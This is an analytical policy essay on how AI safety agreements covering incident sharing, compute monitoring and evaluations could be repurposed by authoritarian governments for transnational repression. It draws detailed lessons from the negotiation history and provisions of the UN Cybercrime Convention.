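# Designing international AI agreements that authoritarian signatories cannot repurpose

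## What would it mean to repurpose an AI agreement?

Several international proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI would have governments exchange information about accidents and misuse, the chips and data centres that AI runs on, and how new models perform in tests. Some of the governments that would receive this information imprison their critics at home and pursue, intimidate or punish them abroad, a practice known as transnational repression. Democracies have exchanged sensitive information with such governments for decades through cybercrime treaties, legal-assistance treaties and police networks. Most of the evidence about how governments could misuse an AI agreement comes from these arrangements.

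Suppose a journalist who fled her country uses a chatbot, run by a company in the country that took her in, to write software that helps readers at home get past the state's internet filter. The company's safety team interprets the prompts as hacking, closes her account and files an incident report, which goes to every member of an international AI safety agreement. Her home government is a member. It replies that the prompts describe an attack on its network infrastructure and asks, in the name of AI safety, who wrote them. An email address or a payment record would be enough to identify her. The letter looks like dozens of others to the official who opens it, and part of it is true, since the software does defeat a security control.

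To repurpose an agreement is to use it, or information obtained through it, for an end other than the one agreed, such as finding or punishing critics. A government can do this without breaking any of the agreement's terms if the drafters left the purpose vague or didn't limit how the information could be used. It can also have mixed motives. For example, a state may want both to protect its network and to find a journalist, and the same information would help it do both.

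### What an AI agreement would move across borders

An AI agreement could have up to three functions, and they differ in how close the information comes to a named person.

Incident sharing comes closest. An AI incident report records an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. Engineers elsewhere can learn from it only if it identifies the model and describes the failure, often including the prompts that led to the failure and the model's replies. These logs may contain account identifiers. Even if they don't, a user who typed the name of her old newspaper into the chat has made herself easier to identify.

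Compute monitoring means tracking the chips and data centres used for AI. In the least intrusive designs, governments would tell each other how many chips there are, where they are and who owns them. More intrusive designs would also track what people do with the chips, so their records would also describe cloud companies' customers, who may include universities, newspapers and exile organisations.

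An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Scores and test methods usually contain little information about individuals. The worry is about know-how, because a technique for getting a model to do something its developer forbids is useful to anyone who wants that thing done.

### Four routes to misuse

The journalist's government took the most direct route, an abusive request. It used the agreement's own channel and cited a permitted reason while concealing the real one. Because someone on the receiving side has to answer such a request, they can refuse it. Whether they do will depend on how much they know about the requesting country, how quickly they have to reply, and what grounds for refusal the agreement gives them.

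A government can make secondary use of data it lawfully received without lying to anyone. Suppose the company's original report already contained the prompts and an account number, and her government properly received it to patch its own systems. Its security service could then read the same file without making another request that a foreign official could refuse, and foreigners would seldom find out. AI makes this easier. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, describe security forces using it to search personal messages, social media posts, bank records and location data far faster than people could. An intelligence service may be able to identify someone by matching an account number against records like these, even if the number meant nothing to the engineers who shared it.

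A government can also invoke the agreement to justify domestic laws. If the text obliges members to prevent the misuse of advanced models, a legislature can require every chatbot user to register under a real name, and ministers can tell objectors that an international commitment leaves them no choice. Rules on data sharing don't prevent this, because no data has crossed a border. Prevention depends on how narrowly the drafters defined the duty. A real-name law also makes secondary use easier, because it links every domestic account number to an identifiable person.

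The last route is to expand the agreement's scope after it is in force. Members might begin with AI systems that escape human control, add AI-assisted cybercrime a few years later, and then add false information. They could do so by amendment, by a protocol (a supplementary treaty), or simply by letting a technical committee lengthen its list of reportable incidents. False information is already near the agenda. On 24 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that countries should agree common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he named AI-driven falsehoods as one of three particular risks to peace and security. He was concerned about polarisation and the loss of trust in institutions, but a government that prosecutes criticism as falsehood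 could adopt his wording unchanged.

### The legal terms

Lawyers have long worked on versions of this problem, mostly in criminal matters, and a few of their terms recur in every later argument.

Mutual legal assistance is formal help that one state gives another in obtaining evidence for a criminal case. For example, prosecutors in the journalist's home country could ask the justice ministry of her host country for her chat logs, and a judge there could order the company to produce them. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person to another state for trial or punishment. The same prosecutors, who now have her address, could ask the host country to arrest her and send her back.

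Dual criminality requires conduct to be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state before the requested state helps. If a journalist living abroad is charged with insulting the president, and her host country has no such offence, the request fails. The condition protects her much less if the charge is unauthorised access to a computer, which is a crime in most countries. A persecution refusal clause covers some of that gap. It lets a state refuse to help when it has substantial grounds to believe that a request aims to punish someone for politics, religion, ethnicity or a similar characteristic. The host country could therefore refuse a request based on even a well-drafted hacking charge if prosecutors had brought the same charge against every editor at her old newspaper in the same week.

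A use limitation requires the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the sender supplied it. For example, a ministry that received a user's prompts to repair a network may not share them with a prosecutor. Onward transfer means passing information received under an agreement to another state or body, such as when the user's home government sends her file to the security service of a neighbouring country where her brother lives.

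Overlapping memberships make onward transfer more of a practical concern. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, a US-led AI grouping, and WAICO, its Chinese-led counterpart, because it wants technology from both powers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. This doesn't imply that Kazakhstan relays what it learns in one grouping to the other, but a sender who wants to keep information within one group has to consider which other agreements the group's members have signed.

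Most of these protections assume a criminal case, in which a named authority alleges a specific offence and a ministry or court reviews the papers. AI safety bodies would mainly exchange technical reports, with no suspect and no charge. Dual criminality doesn't apply to such reports, and a right to refuse requests offers little protection when reports go to all members automatically. Use limitation and control over onward transfer could still apply, but both depend on the recipient complying after it has the data. The sender's other option is to leave out the sensitive parts.

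### Which governments count as authoritarian

An authoritarian signatory is a country that has joined an agreement and whose government is not effectively constrained by free elections, independent courts or a free press. The two most widely used measures come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and Freedom House, an American non-profit. V-Dem asks country experts to score many detailed questions, combines their answers statistically, and sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. Freedom House scores countries out of 100 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, and labels each one Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

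V-Dem and Freedom House agree about countries at the extremes but disagree about those in the middle. For years V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy while Freedom House rated it Partly Free, so the drafters of a treaty that excluded "autocracies" would have had to choose between them. Neither index was designed to decide who may join an agreement, and a membership threshold would invite lobbying over the scores.

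A harder problem is that a country can become more repressive after it joins. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score on a measure of digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China, Russia and Myanmar, and also, from a low base, in the United States, Argentina and Italy. Members therefore learn little from a check on the day of accession about who will hold their data ten years later, although a rise from a low base does not make a country authoritarian. Countries can also move away from autocracy. Feldstein and Joshi cite Hungary, where voters removed a powerful incumbent after an increasingly autocratic period.

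A government can also abuse an agreement while remaining democratic. An elected government with a grudge against a leaker, a protest movement or a foreign journalist can use the same channel, and its requests will probably meet less suspicion. For both reasons, a design that relies only on excluding or watching certain countries misses much of the risk. Safeguards that apply to every member work better and are easier to negotiate, since nobody has to say which governments they are meant for.

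### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

On 9 November 2026 a group of leaders and company heads signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The fullest version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers two of the three functions. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and agree to publish their non-sensitive findings, with a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. The wording on incidents is softer, as they "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, both between governments and with companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Policy makers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, whose names would also need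 protection.

The declaration does not mention computing power, and it does not limit what a recipient may do with shared information. That is normal for a political statement, but anyone who turns it into a working system will have to add such a limit.

The Paris Call's membership already raises the question of authoritarian signatories. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Freedom House rates Bahrain Not Free. The Dutch government's list, a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and by 23 November Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call is too weak,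 as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The two concerns conflict somewhat, because stronger duties to report would make the Call more useful for safety but would also give Bahrain more information.

Guterres went further on 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, and argued that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will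 fall during his successor's term. A framework negotiated at the UN would be open to every government, including the most repressive. Its supporters see that breadth as the point, since 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

Britain's proposal is narrower in membership and no further along. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.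 The reference to bad actors would need careful drafting, since governments differ greatly over who they are. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, all of which Feldstein and Joshi list among authoritarian states. Leaving out China, at least, is not an obvious answer, because the plan needs both Chinese and American support, as *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out.

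Other efforts are at a similar stage. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. The same month, President Trump convened technology executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents that month.

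Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the more ambitious ones have no text yet. No AI agreement has run long enough to produce a record of abuse, so the risks described here are largely inferred from other treaties. The inference is fairly strong for incident sharing, because a government's request to learn who wrote a set of prompts is much like its request to a foreign police force to learn who owns a phone. It is weaker for compute monitoring and evaluations, which have no close counterpart in criminal cooperation. The nearest precedents are the treaties on cybercrime, especially the UN Cybercrime Convention of December 2024, whose negotiators argued over many of the same safeguards.

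## How were the cybercrime treaties negotiated?

Governments have negotiated two cybercrime treaties that countries on any continent can join. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that now has 46 member states, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, after Russia had spent more than a decade campaigning for an alternative to the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty left out most of the offences Russia wanted, and Russia is now trying to add them, along with new ones for AI, through a supplementary protocol.

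### Why Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention

Russian officials helped draft the Budapest Convention, but Russia became the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Its stated objection was to Article 32(b), which lets police in one member state open data stored in another, without telling that state's government, if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. For example, a suspect in Lisbon might unlock an email account for the officers questioning him when the messages are stored on a server in Warsaw. OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* cites a 2014 article in which a Russian official, Andrey Krutskikh, and an academic, Anatoly Streltsov, argued that such cross-border investigations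 violate state sovereignty. Alexander Seger, the former secretary of the committee that oversees the convention, has maintained that Russia misread Article 32(b).

Russia's own later account makes its sovereignty objection look weaker. *The First Global Treaty against Cybercrime*, the Russian Foreign Ministry's history of the UN talks, describes this kind of access as "a daily, routine professional practice". It also concedes that Article 27 of the UN treaty, which lets a state order anyone on its territory to hand over data they control, may reach further abroad than Article 32(b) does in the most common case. Sovereignty was therefore probably not Russia's only reason for objecting. In Just Security, Seger describes Russia's "information security" proposals from 2000 to 2022 as offshoots of its domestic policies.

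The ministry also complained that states outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest Convention only by invitation, which it likens to admission to a select club of "developed democracies". The rule never kept Russia out, since it belonged to the Council until 2022 and could have signed at any time before then. But the complaint appealed to governments that had played no part in the drafting, even as more than 80 countries joined, including Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines.

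### From a Russian draft to a divided vote

Russia began pressing openly for a UN treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026). Western governments replied that countries needed training and practical help more than years of negotiation over a parallel text. But Russia presented a draft in July 2016 at a St Petersburg forum for security chiefs, held under the auspices of the FSB, its domestic security service, and sent a public version to the UN in October 2017. The 2016 draft was about "cybercrime", but by 2017 the title referred to "information crime", and Meduza notes that the scope extended even to administrative offences, breaches too minor to count as crimes.

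In 2019 Russia asked the General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee. Accounts of the result differ because there were two votes. In November the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles crime and human rights, approved the proposal by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. The full Assembly gave final approval on 27 December by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, so the proposal passed with the support of fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and many African and Asian states voted with Russia, while the EU countries, the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan voted against.

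The losing side then chose to join the talks rather than boycott them. Pavlova and colleagues argue that this gave the process legitimacy and put at risk the West's long-standing aim of keeping Budapest as the main treaty, but that taking part also allowed Western delegations to defeat many Russian proposals. One of them, Christopher Painter, used to be the US State Department's chief cyber diplomat, so this is partly an insider's view. The outcome supports their point about the Russian proposals, since even the Russian Foreign Ministry admits that little of Russia's initial draft survives in the treaty.

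Russia submitted a new draft in 2021, and the committee began meeting in early 2022. It failed to finish at its planned final session in February 2024 and reconvened in New York that July.

### What the two sides traded

The dispute over the title was about how much the treaty would cover. "Cybercrime" suggests hacking and malware. Russia preferred "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", which could cover almost any offence, including posting a banned leaflet online. The negotiators settled on "cybercrime" followed by a 28-word subtitle that mentions both communications technology and evidence of serious crimes. Russia still objects and plans to issue a statement about the title when it ratifies. Russia got more of what it wanted in the definitions, where the text replaces the Budapest Convention's "computer system" with "information and communications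 technology system". Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The Final Call*, a policy brief that the British Foreign Office helped to fund, warn that the broader term could bring social media posts and private messages within the treaty's scope.

Russia failed to get several of the crimes it proposed into the final treaty. Its 2021 draft included extremism, incitement to subversive activity, the rehabilitation of Nazism, and creating digital information to mislead users. The treaty's offences are instead mainly hacking, computer fraud, sexual offences against children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering. The Record reported that China had also proposed an offence of spreading false information. Britain argued that the treaty's offences should not undermine freedom of expression.

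Russia cited terrorism and trafficking to argue for a longer list. In a statement to the final session, the Russian Federation (2024) pointed to the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow that March, which it said the attackers had prepared using communications technology, and argued that no universal mechanism existed for cooperating against such plots. Terrorists do organise online, and police do need foreign evidence to stop them. But Meduza points out that Russia, like some other governments, often charges political opponents with extremism or terrorism.

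The treaty's evidence-sharing rules cover more crimes than the treaty itself lists. States can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Canada and New Zealand led an unsuccessful effort to narrow this scope. Walker and Oliveira report that most governments had agreed on it from early on because they had joined the talks to get access to evidence. So although the negotiators kept speech offences off the list of crimes, a state can still request evidence about them if its own law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

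The negotiators also disagreed about when cooperation could begin. Russia wanted cooperation to cover the detection and prevention of crime. An interpretative note extends "criminal investigations" to stopping an offence in progress, which Russia counts as a success. Many delegations replied that such notes are not binding.

The last dispute was over human-rights wording. Canada proposed what became Article 6(2), under which nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of rights such as free expression. New Zealand proposed Article 40(22), which lets states refuse to assist persecution. Costa Rica wanted to go further and let states refuse help with any political offence, but failed. China, Russia and Iran counter-proposed that nothing in the treaty should undermine cooperation or "permit discrimination against the legal system of States", according to a working text from August 2023 (UNODC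 2023). Under such a clause, a government that distrusted another's courts could have been accused of breaking the treaty.

The Russian ministry resists the rights clauses because it considers them an unwelcome precedent in a crime treaty and fears that outsiders would use them to blacklist both the state that asks for help and the state that gives it. It also considers them redundant, since a government can already refuse a request that would harm its public order. That last point has some merit, as a government determined to refuse will find grounds. But a specific clause makes refusal easier for an official who would otherwise have to accuse another country of persecution on her own authority. UK government negotiators defended the safeguards as a way to build the trust that cooperation needs.

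Russia also fears that the treaty could be repurposed. The ministry warns that Ukraine and its allies could use it to collect evidence against Russia on the pretext of investigating unrelated crimes, and describes plans for new Russian rules on handling foreign requests.

### The seven votes Iran forced

By 8 August 2024 the chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, had a text that she hoped the committee would approve by consensus. Iran objected and demanded votes on deleting seven provisions. Each deletion needed a two-thirds majority. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the tallies.

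| Provision Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2): no suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 14(1): the words "and without right" in the offence on child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3): optional limits on what counts as such material | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| Article 16(1): the words "and without right" in the offence on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
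| Article 16(3): a further paragraph on intimate images | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| Article 24: conditions and safeguards on investigative powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22): refusal of requests aimed at persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Iran came closest to succeeding on sexual images, where the disputed wording narrows the offences. The phrase "without right", for example, protects people such as police officers who handle the material lawfully. Many governments considered these exceptions contrary to their values, but this disagreement had little to do with pursuing dissidents.

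The votes on Articles 6(2), 24 and 40(22) are more informative about persecution. Russia voted to delete all three safeguards. China abstained on the general statement about human rights in Article 6(2) but voted to delete the right to refuse requests in Article 40(22), which suggests that it objected more to the operative clause than to the principle. India voted to delete both, so not all the opposition came from closed dictatorships. Algeria, Angola and Rwanda voted to keep all three safeguards, although Freedom House rates them Not Free.

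A government can vote to keep a safeguard that barely constrains it. Article 24 leaves the details to each state's domestic law, and Walker and Oliveira point out that its requirement for judicial or other independent review applies only at the domestic level, so a government that controls its judges can accept it. The clause that lets states refuse requests on grounds of persecution is harder to neutralise because the country receiving the request decides whether to refuse. Nobody called a vote on the wide scope of evidence sharing, which governments on both sides supported.

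After losing all seven votes, Iran let the text pass, and the committee approved it without a vote. Pavlova and colleagues attribute the sudden agreement more to fatigue than to shared views. The talks had been especially hard on small countries, whose negotiators often also handled cybercrime cases at home.

### Many signatures, few ratifications

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 states signed at the ceremony. By 4 December 2026 the number had reached 96, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The signatories include Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members. Most of the increase came after May, when the count was 74, perhaps because the signing period ends on 31 December.

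A state that signs the treaty must still ratify it to become a party, and the treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified it. Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, told TASS in April that he expected Russia to finish ratifying by the end of the year. Russia plans to attach reservations, which are statements that limit how a treaty applies to the state making them.

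The United States has not signed the UN treaty. Its absence matters more than most because American companies hold much of the world's electronic evidence. Pavlova and colleagues argue that if the US and a handful of its allies stay out, that evidence will be unavailable through the UN treaty, and the Budapest Convention will remain the only practical option. How useful the UN treaty is to police, and to governments that would abuse police cooperation, therefore depends heavily on which democracies ratify it.

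### Who may watch

The treaty provides for a Conference of the States Parties to oversee how members apply it, and the negotiating committee met in Vienna in January 2026 to write the conference's rules. The committee failed to agree on them, mainly because of a dispute over whether campaign groups, companies and academics could attend as observers.

Ian Tennant, of the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes two competing models for the participation of outside groups. The Western bloc favoured broad participation, with automatic attendance for groups that already have consultative status at the UN. The African Group, Russia, Iran and North Korea wanted much stricter vetting. Opponents of open access argued that the conference is a body for states. They also wanted to keep observers out of the technical working groups and restrict what observers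 could discuss, particularly criticism of governments. The EU replied that governments cannot fight cybercrime alone and need outside expertise in the working groups too.

On the last afternoon, the chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia of Brazil, offered wording that left access to the working groups open to interpretation. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he asked whether delegates accepted the text, expressed surprise that nobody objected, and then noticed that Egypt wanted to speak. Egypt rejected the wording on behalf of the African Group.

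The dispute affects how misuse would be discovered. The victim of an abusive request often doesn't know about it, and both governments involved have reasons to keep quiet. Campaign groups and companies are most likely to notice a pattern, but a rule against naming specific countries would stop them from describing it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) lists such a restriction among the proposals still under discussion in November.

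### A protocol before the treaty is in force

Russia secured another chance to add offences from its longer list through the same resolution that adopted the treaty. Resolution 79/243 directs the committee to negotiate a supplementary protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate". It sets the first ten-day session for two years after adoption and the second for the following calendar year, whether or not the treaty has entered into force by then.

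Russia claimed in a 2024 statement that when it first proposed its longer list of offences, Western delegations answered that such offences could go into a later protocol. If so, a remark meant to postpone an argument became a promise that Russia could later invoke. By the final session, Russia was offering a protocol as the only alternative to a broad list in the treaty itself. Ecuador, Liechtenstein, South Africa and Vanuatu objected that it was too early to plan additions to a text that nobody had applied. Mexico proposed raising the number of ratifications needed for entry into force from 40 to 60, partly so that more states would have a say over any protocol. As a compromise, the treaty needs only 40 ratifications, but Article 62 requires 60 parties before the conference can consider adopting a protocol, and adoption takes a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

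China and Russia submitted their proposals in the summer of 2026. Anjum and Abdalla report that China's proposal covers terrorism, extortion, online gambling and intellectual property, and would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that a customer was using those services for crime.

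Russia's draft is broader, covering extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, among many others. A catch-all provision would preserve states' power to criminalise any other intentional unlawful act committed through communications technology that causes substantial harm. The government bringing the charge would presumably decide what was unlawful and how much harm was substantial. In its history of the talks, Russia's Foreign Ministry had predicted a protocol containing only new offences, but Russia's proposals also cover electronic surveillance and online undercover operations. The ministry also complained in that history that the main treaty left out covert investigative techniques, so Russia seems to be trying to recover investigative powers as well as offences.

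Both governments present this as keeping up with technology. *Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council the protocol is needed to prevent terrorists from using new technologies. Sergei Plokhov, a senior official in the Russian prosecutor general's office, wants the convention to define AI terms and cover more of the crimes increasingly committed online, according to РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) states China's general view that AI lowers the threshold for cyberattacks and exposes critical infrastructure to greater risk. The concern has some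 basis, since AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026.

New offences could expose critics to extradition and the seizure of assets, which apply only to crimes that the treaty establishes. If a protocol added extremism, a member could request an exile's arrest and surrender as well as her emails. The protocol would also weaken dual criminality, because every state that joined would have to create the matching crime at home. Meduza suggests that Russia could try to pursue people who support the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, or who "discredit" the army. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but exiles living in those states would still be at risk.

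### How other governments replied

Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States called the talks on a protocol premature and wanted states to decide whether they needed one before discussing its contents.

Other sceptics proposed tests that a new offence should pass. Britain, which had said in 2024 that there was no consensus on further crimes, would first ask whether the convention is insufficient, and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap. New Zealand argued that a new technology or criminal threat does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. Norway opposed new offences if technology doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, or if existing agreements deal with it. The EU called for an evidence-based assessment of needs, and for any new offence to be clearly defined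 and specific to cyberspace.

Brazil was more willing to proceed. It raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children as a possible subject, but warned against including offences on which states disagree too much. Nigeria and Ecuador took similar positions. Like Russia, these three countries have a use for a protocol, as do countries in Africa and Asia with serious online fraud.

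The tests would not all exclude the same offences. A general offence of criminal AI use would probably fail Britain's, because the convention is technologically neutral and already makes breaking into a computer a crime, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. China's false-information offence is harder to exclude. AI changes the scale on which one person can produce convincing falsehoods, so China could argue that its proposal meets that part of Norway's test. The EU's demand for clear definition is a better objection, because states don't agree on who decides what is false. Requiring intent is little protection where the prosecutor and the judge both answer to the government that the statement criticised.

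The committee will meet again in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). It is unclear how much of that time will go to the protocol. Saboia said in January 2026 that the unfinished rules on observers would have to come first, and that the protocol might have to wait another year. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, urges the EU in its *GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence* to insist on finishing the observer rules first and to use any protocol to strengthen the treaty's safeguards.

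### When a treaty's scope can be reopened

Russia's proposals for the protocol revive much of what it lost in the main talks less than two years earlier, including provisions on extremism, arms and drug trafficking, inducement to suicide and offences about history. A government that cares more than others about an issue, and has enough diplomats, can keep raising it after its opponents have moved their experts to other work.

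Reopening a treaty is not an abuse in itself. The Budapest Convention has two protocols. The first, from 2003, requires members to criminalise some racist and xenophobic material online, which is also a kind of speech offence. The second, from 2022, speeds up access to electronic evidence. The UN case differs partly in timing, because states are proposing additions before there is any record of how the treaty works or how often members abuse it. It also differs in membership. Its governments agreed to share evidence so widely when the list of crimes was short, and a longer list would change that bargain without strengthening the clause that lets states refuse requests aimed at persecution.

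Models change too quickly for any list of dangers to last, so an AI agreement could not avoid the problem by fixing its scope permanently. Its drafters could still make additions depend on evidence from practice and require stronger protections whenever the scope grows. Pavlova and colleagues expect Russia and others to use AI provisions in the protocol to test support for a treaty on AI "safety", so the drafters might also inherit definitions written in Vienna for prosecutors rather than engineers.

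## What does the UN Cybercrime Convention let a government request?

A member of the UN Cybercrime Convention can ask any other member for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. For the eleven kinds of crime that the treaty defines, it can also ask for the suspect's arrest and extradition. The government that receives the request may, but need not, refuse on several grounds, including suspected persecution.

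The convention is not yet in force, and Anjum and Abdalla describe it as untested. No government has sent a request under it and no court has interpreted it, so predictions about its use must rely on its wording and on experience with similar treaties.

### Which crimes count

The final text appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). Articles 7 to 17 require members to outlaw unauthorised access to computer systems, interception, interference with data or systems, trade in hacking tools, forgery, fraud, sexual offences involving children or intimate images, and laundering the proceeds. The side-by-side table in the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty* shows that the hacking and forgery articles closely follow the Budapest Convention.

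Even this short list leaves governments some latitude. Article 7 covers access "without right" and lets states choose whether to require that the person broke through a security measure or had a dishonest purpose. A state that required neither could prosecute a reporter who found an unprotected ministry file by guessing its web address. Security researchers face a similar risk. Article 11 exempts people who make or possess hacking tools for authorised testing, but this doesn't clearly protect someone who looked for a flaw without permission. Article 53 only lists recognition of researchers' work among the preventive measures that states might take.

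The rules on evidence reach much further. Under Articles 35 and 40, members help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which Article 2(h) defines solely by a maximum sentence of at least four years. The maximum allowed by law counts, even if a court would impose a shorter sentence. Murder qualifies, and so does an insult, a leaflet or a prayer meeting if national law makes it punishable by four years in prison. A parliament can also make an existing offence qualify, without other members' consent, by raising its maximum sentence from three years to four.

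Article 2(h) does not specify whose law sets the maximum penalty. Meduza takes the rule to mean that both countries must treat the act as a serious crime, but the text contains no such condition. The more natural reading is that the requesting state's law decides, since that state is investigating the offence. A government that received a request could argue otherwise. If the two governments failed to agree, either could take the dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them had opted out of that procedure when it joined the convention.

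The convention covers even more offences in domestic investigations, because Article 23 requires members to make their new investigative powers available for electronic evidence of any criminal offence, with no minimum sentence. A minister who wanted to search phones over minor public-order offences could cite this as a treaty obligation.

### Powers over companies and their staff

Foreign requests depend on powers that each member must first give its own authorities. The authorities must use these powers for "specific criminal investigations or proceedings", so the treaty does not require anyone to store the whole population's internet traffic.

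Article 27 requires states to let their authorities order anyone on their territory to hand over data that person controls. Authorities must also be able to order any service provider that offers its services there to hand over subscriber information, such as a user's name, address, telephone number and payment details. The second power applies even if the company has no office in the country, so a government could try to identify an exile by writing directly to the company, without going through foreign officials. Article 5 bars states from exercising their powers on one another's territory, so a company with no staff or assets in the country could probably ignore the letter, but even a small sales office there would make that harder.

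The treaty defines a service provider mainly as an entity that lets users communicate, and lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot company qualifies. The dispute would matter only for the second power, because an order to a person on the state's territory can cover any electronic data, including chat logs.

Article 28(4) lets authorities compel anyone who knows how a system works, or how its owner protects it, to provide, "as is reasonable", the information they need for a search. This would usually be an administrator's password. On a broad reading, it could include an engineer's knowledge of an unfixed security flaw. But the duty covers only information, so the article does not require anyone to write new software for the police.

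Articles 29 and 30 cover live surveillance. Authorities must be able to collect traffic data, which records who communicated with whom, when and for how long. They must also be able to intercept the content of messages for a range of serious offences that each country chooses. Companies have to assist only within their "existing technical capability", so an encrypted messaging service would not have to redesign its product. Companies must keep the surveillance secret, and neither article sets an end date for the secrecy.

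The convention places only a weak duty on countries to help each other with live surveillance. Under Articles 45 and 46, members need only "endeavour" to help, and when a request is for the content of messages, only as far as their laws and other treaties permit. The duty is stronger for stored data, where Article 40 requires members to give "the widest measure of mutual legal assistance". A request for an exile's old emails therefore has much more legal force than a request to listen to her calls.

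### The fast channels

Article 41 requires every member to staff a contact point day and night. The contact point must help with technical advice, preserving data, collecting evidence and locating suspects. It can do this itself if national law and practice allow, or get another agency to do it. Police need this kind of contact because data disappears quickly and a kidnapping investigation can't wait until a ministry opens.

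Locating suspects is the most dangerous item on that list for an exile, because a government that wants to intimidate or abduct someone can do more with a street address than with an email archive. It is unclear whether the duty to locate suspects covers people suspected of any serious crime. The opening paragraph of Article 41 mentions serious crime only in connection with electronic evidence, which suggests that the duty applies only to the treaty's own offences, but the list of tasks makes no such distinction. Article 41 also has no grounds for refusal of its own. The persecution clause in Article 40 applies to "mutual legal assistance", and a police officer who answers a quick question from abroad may not think of the answer as mutual legal assistance.

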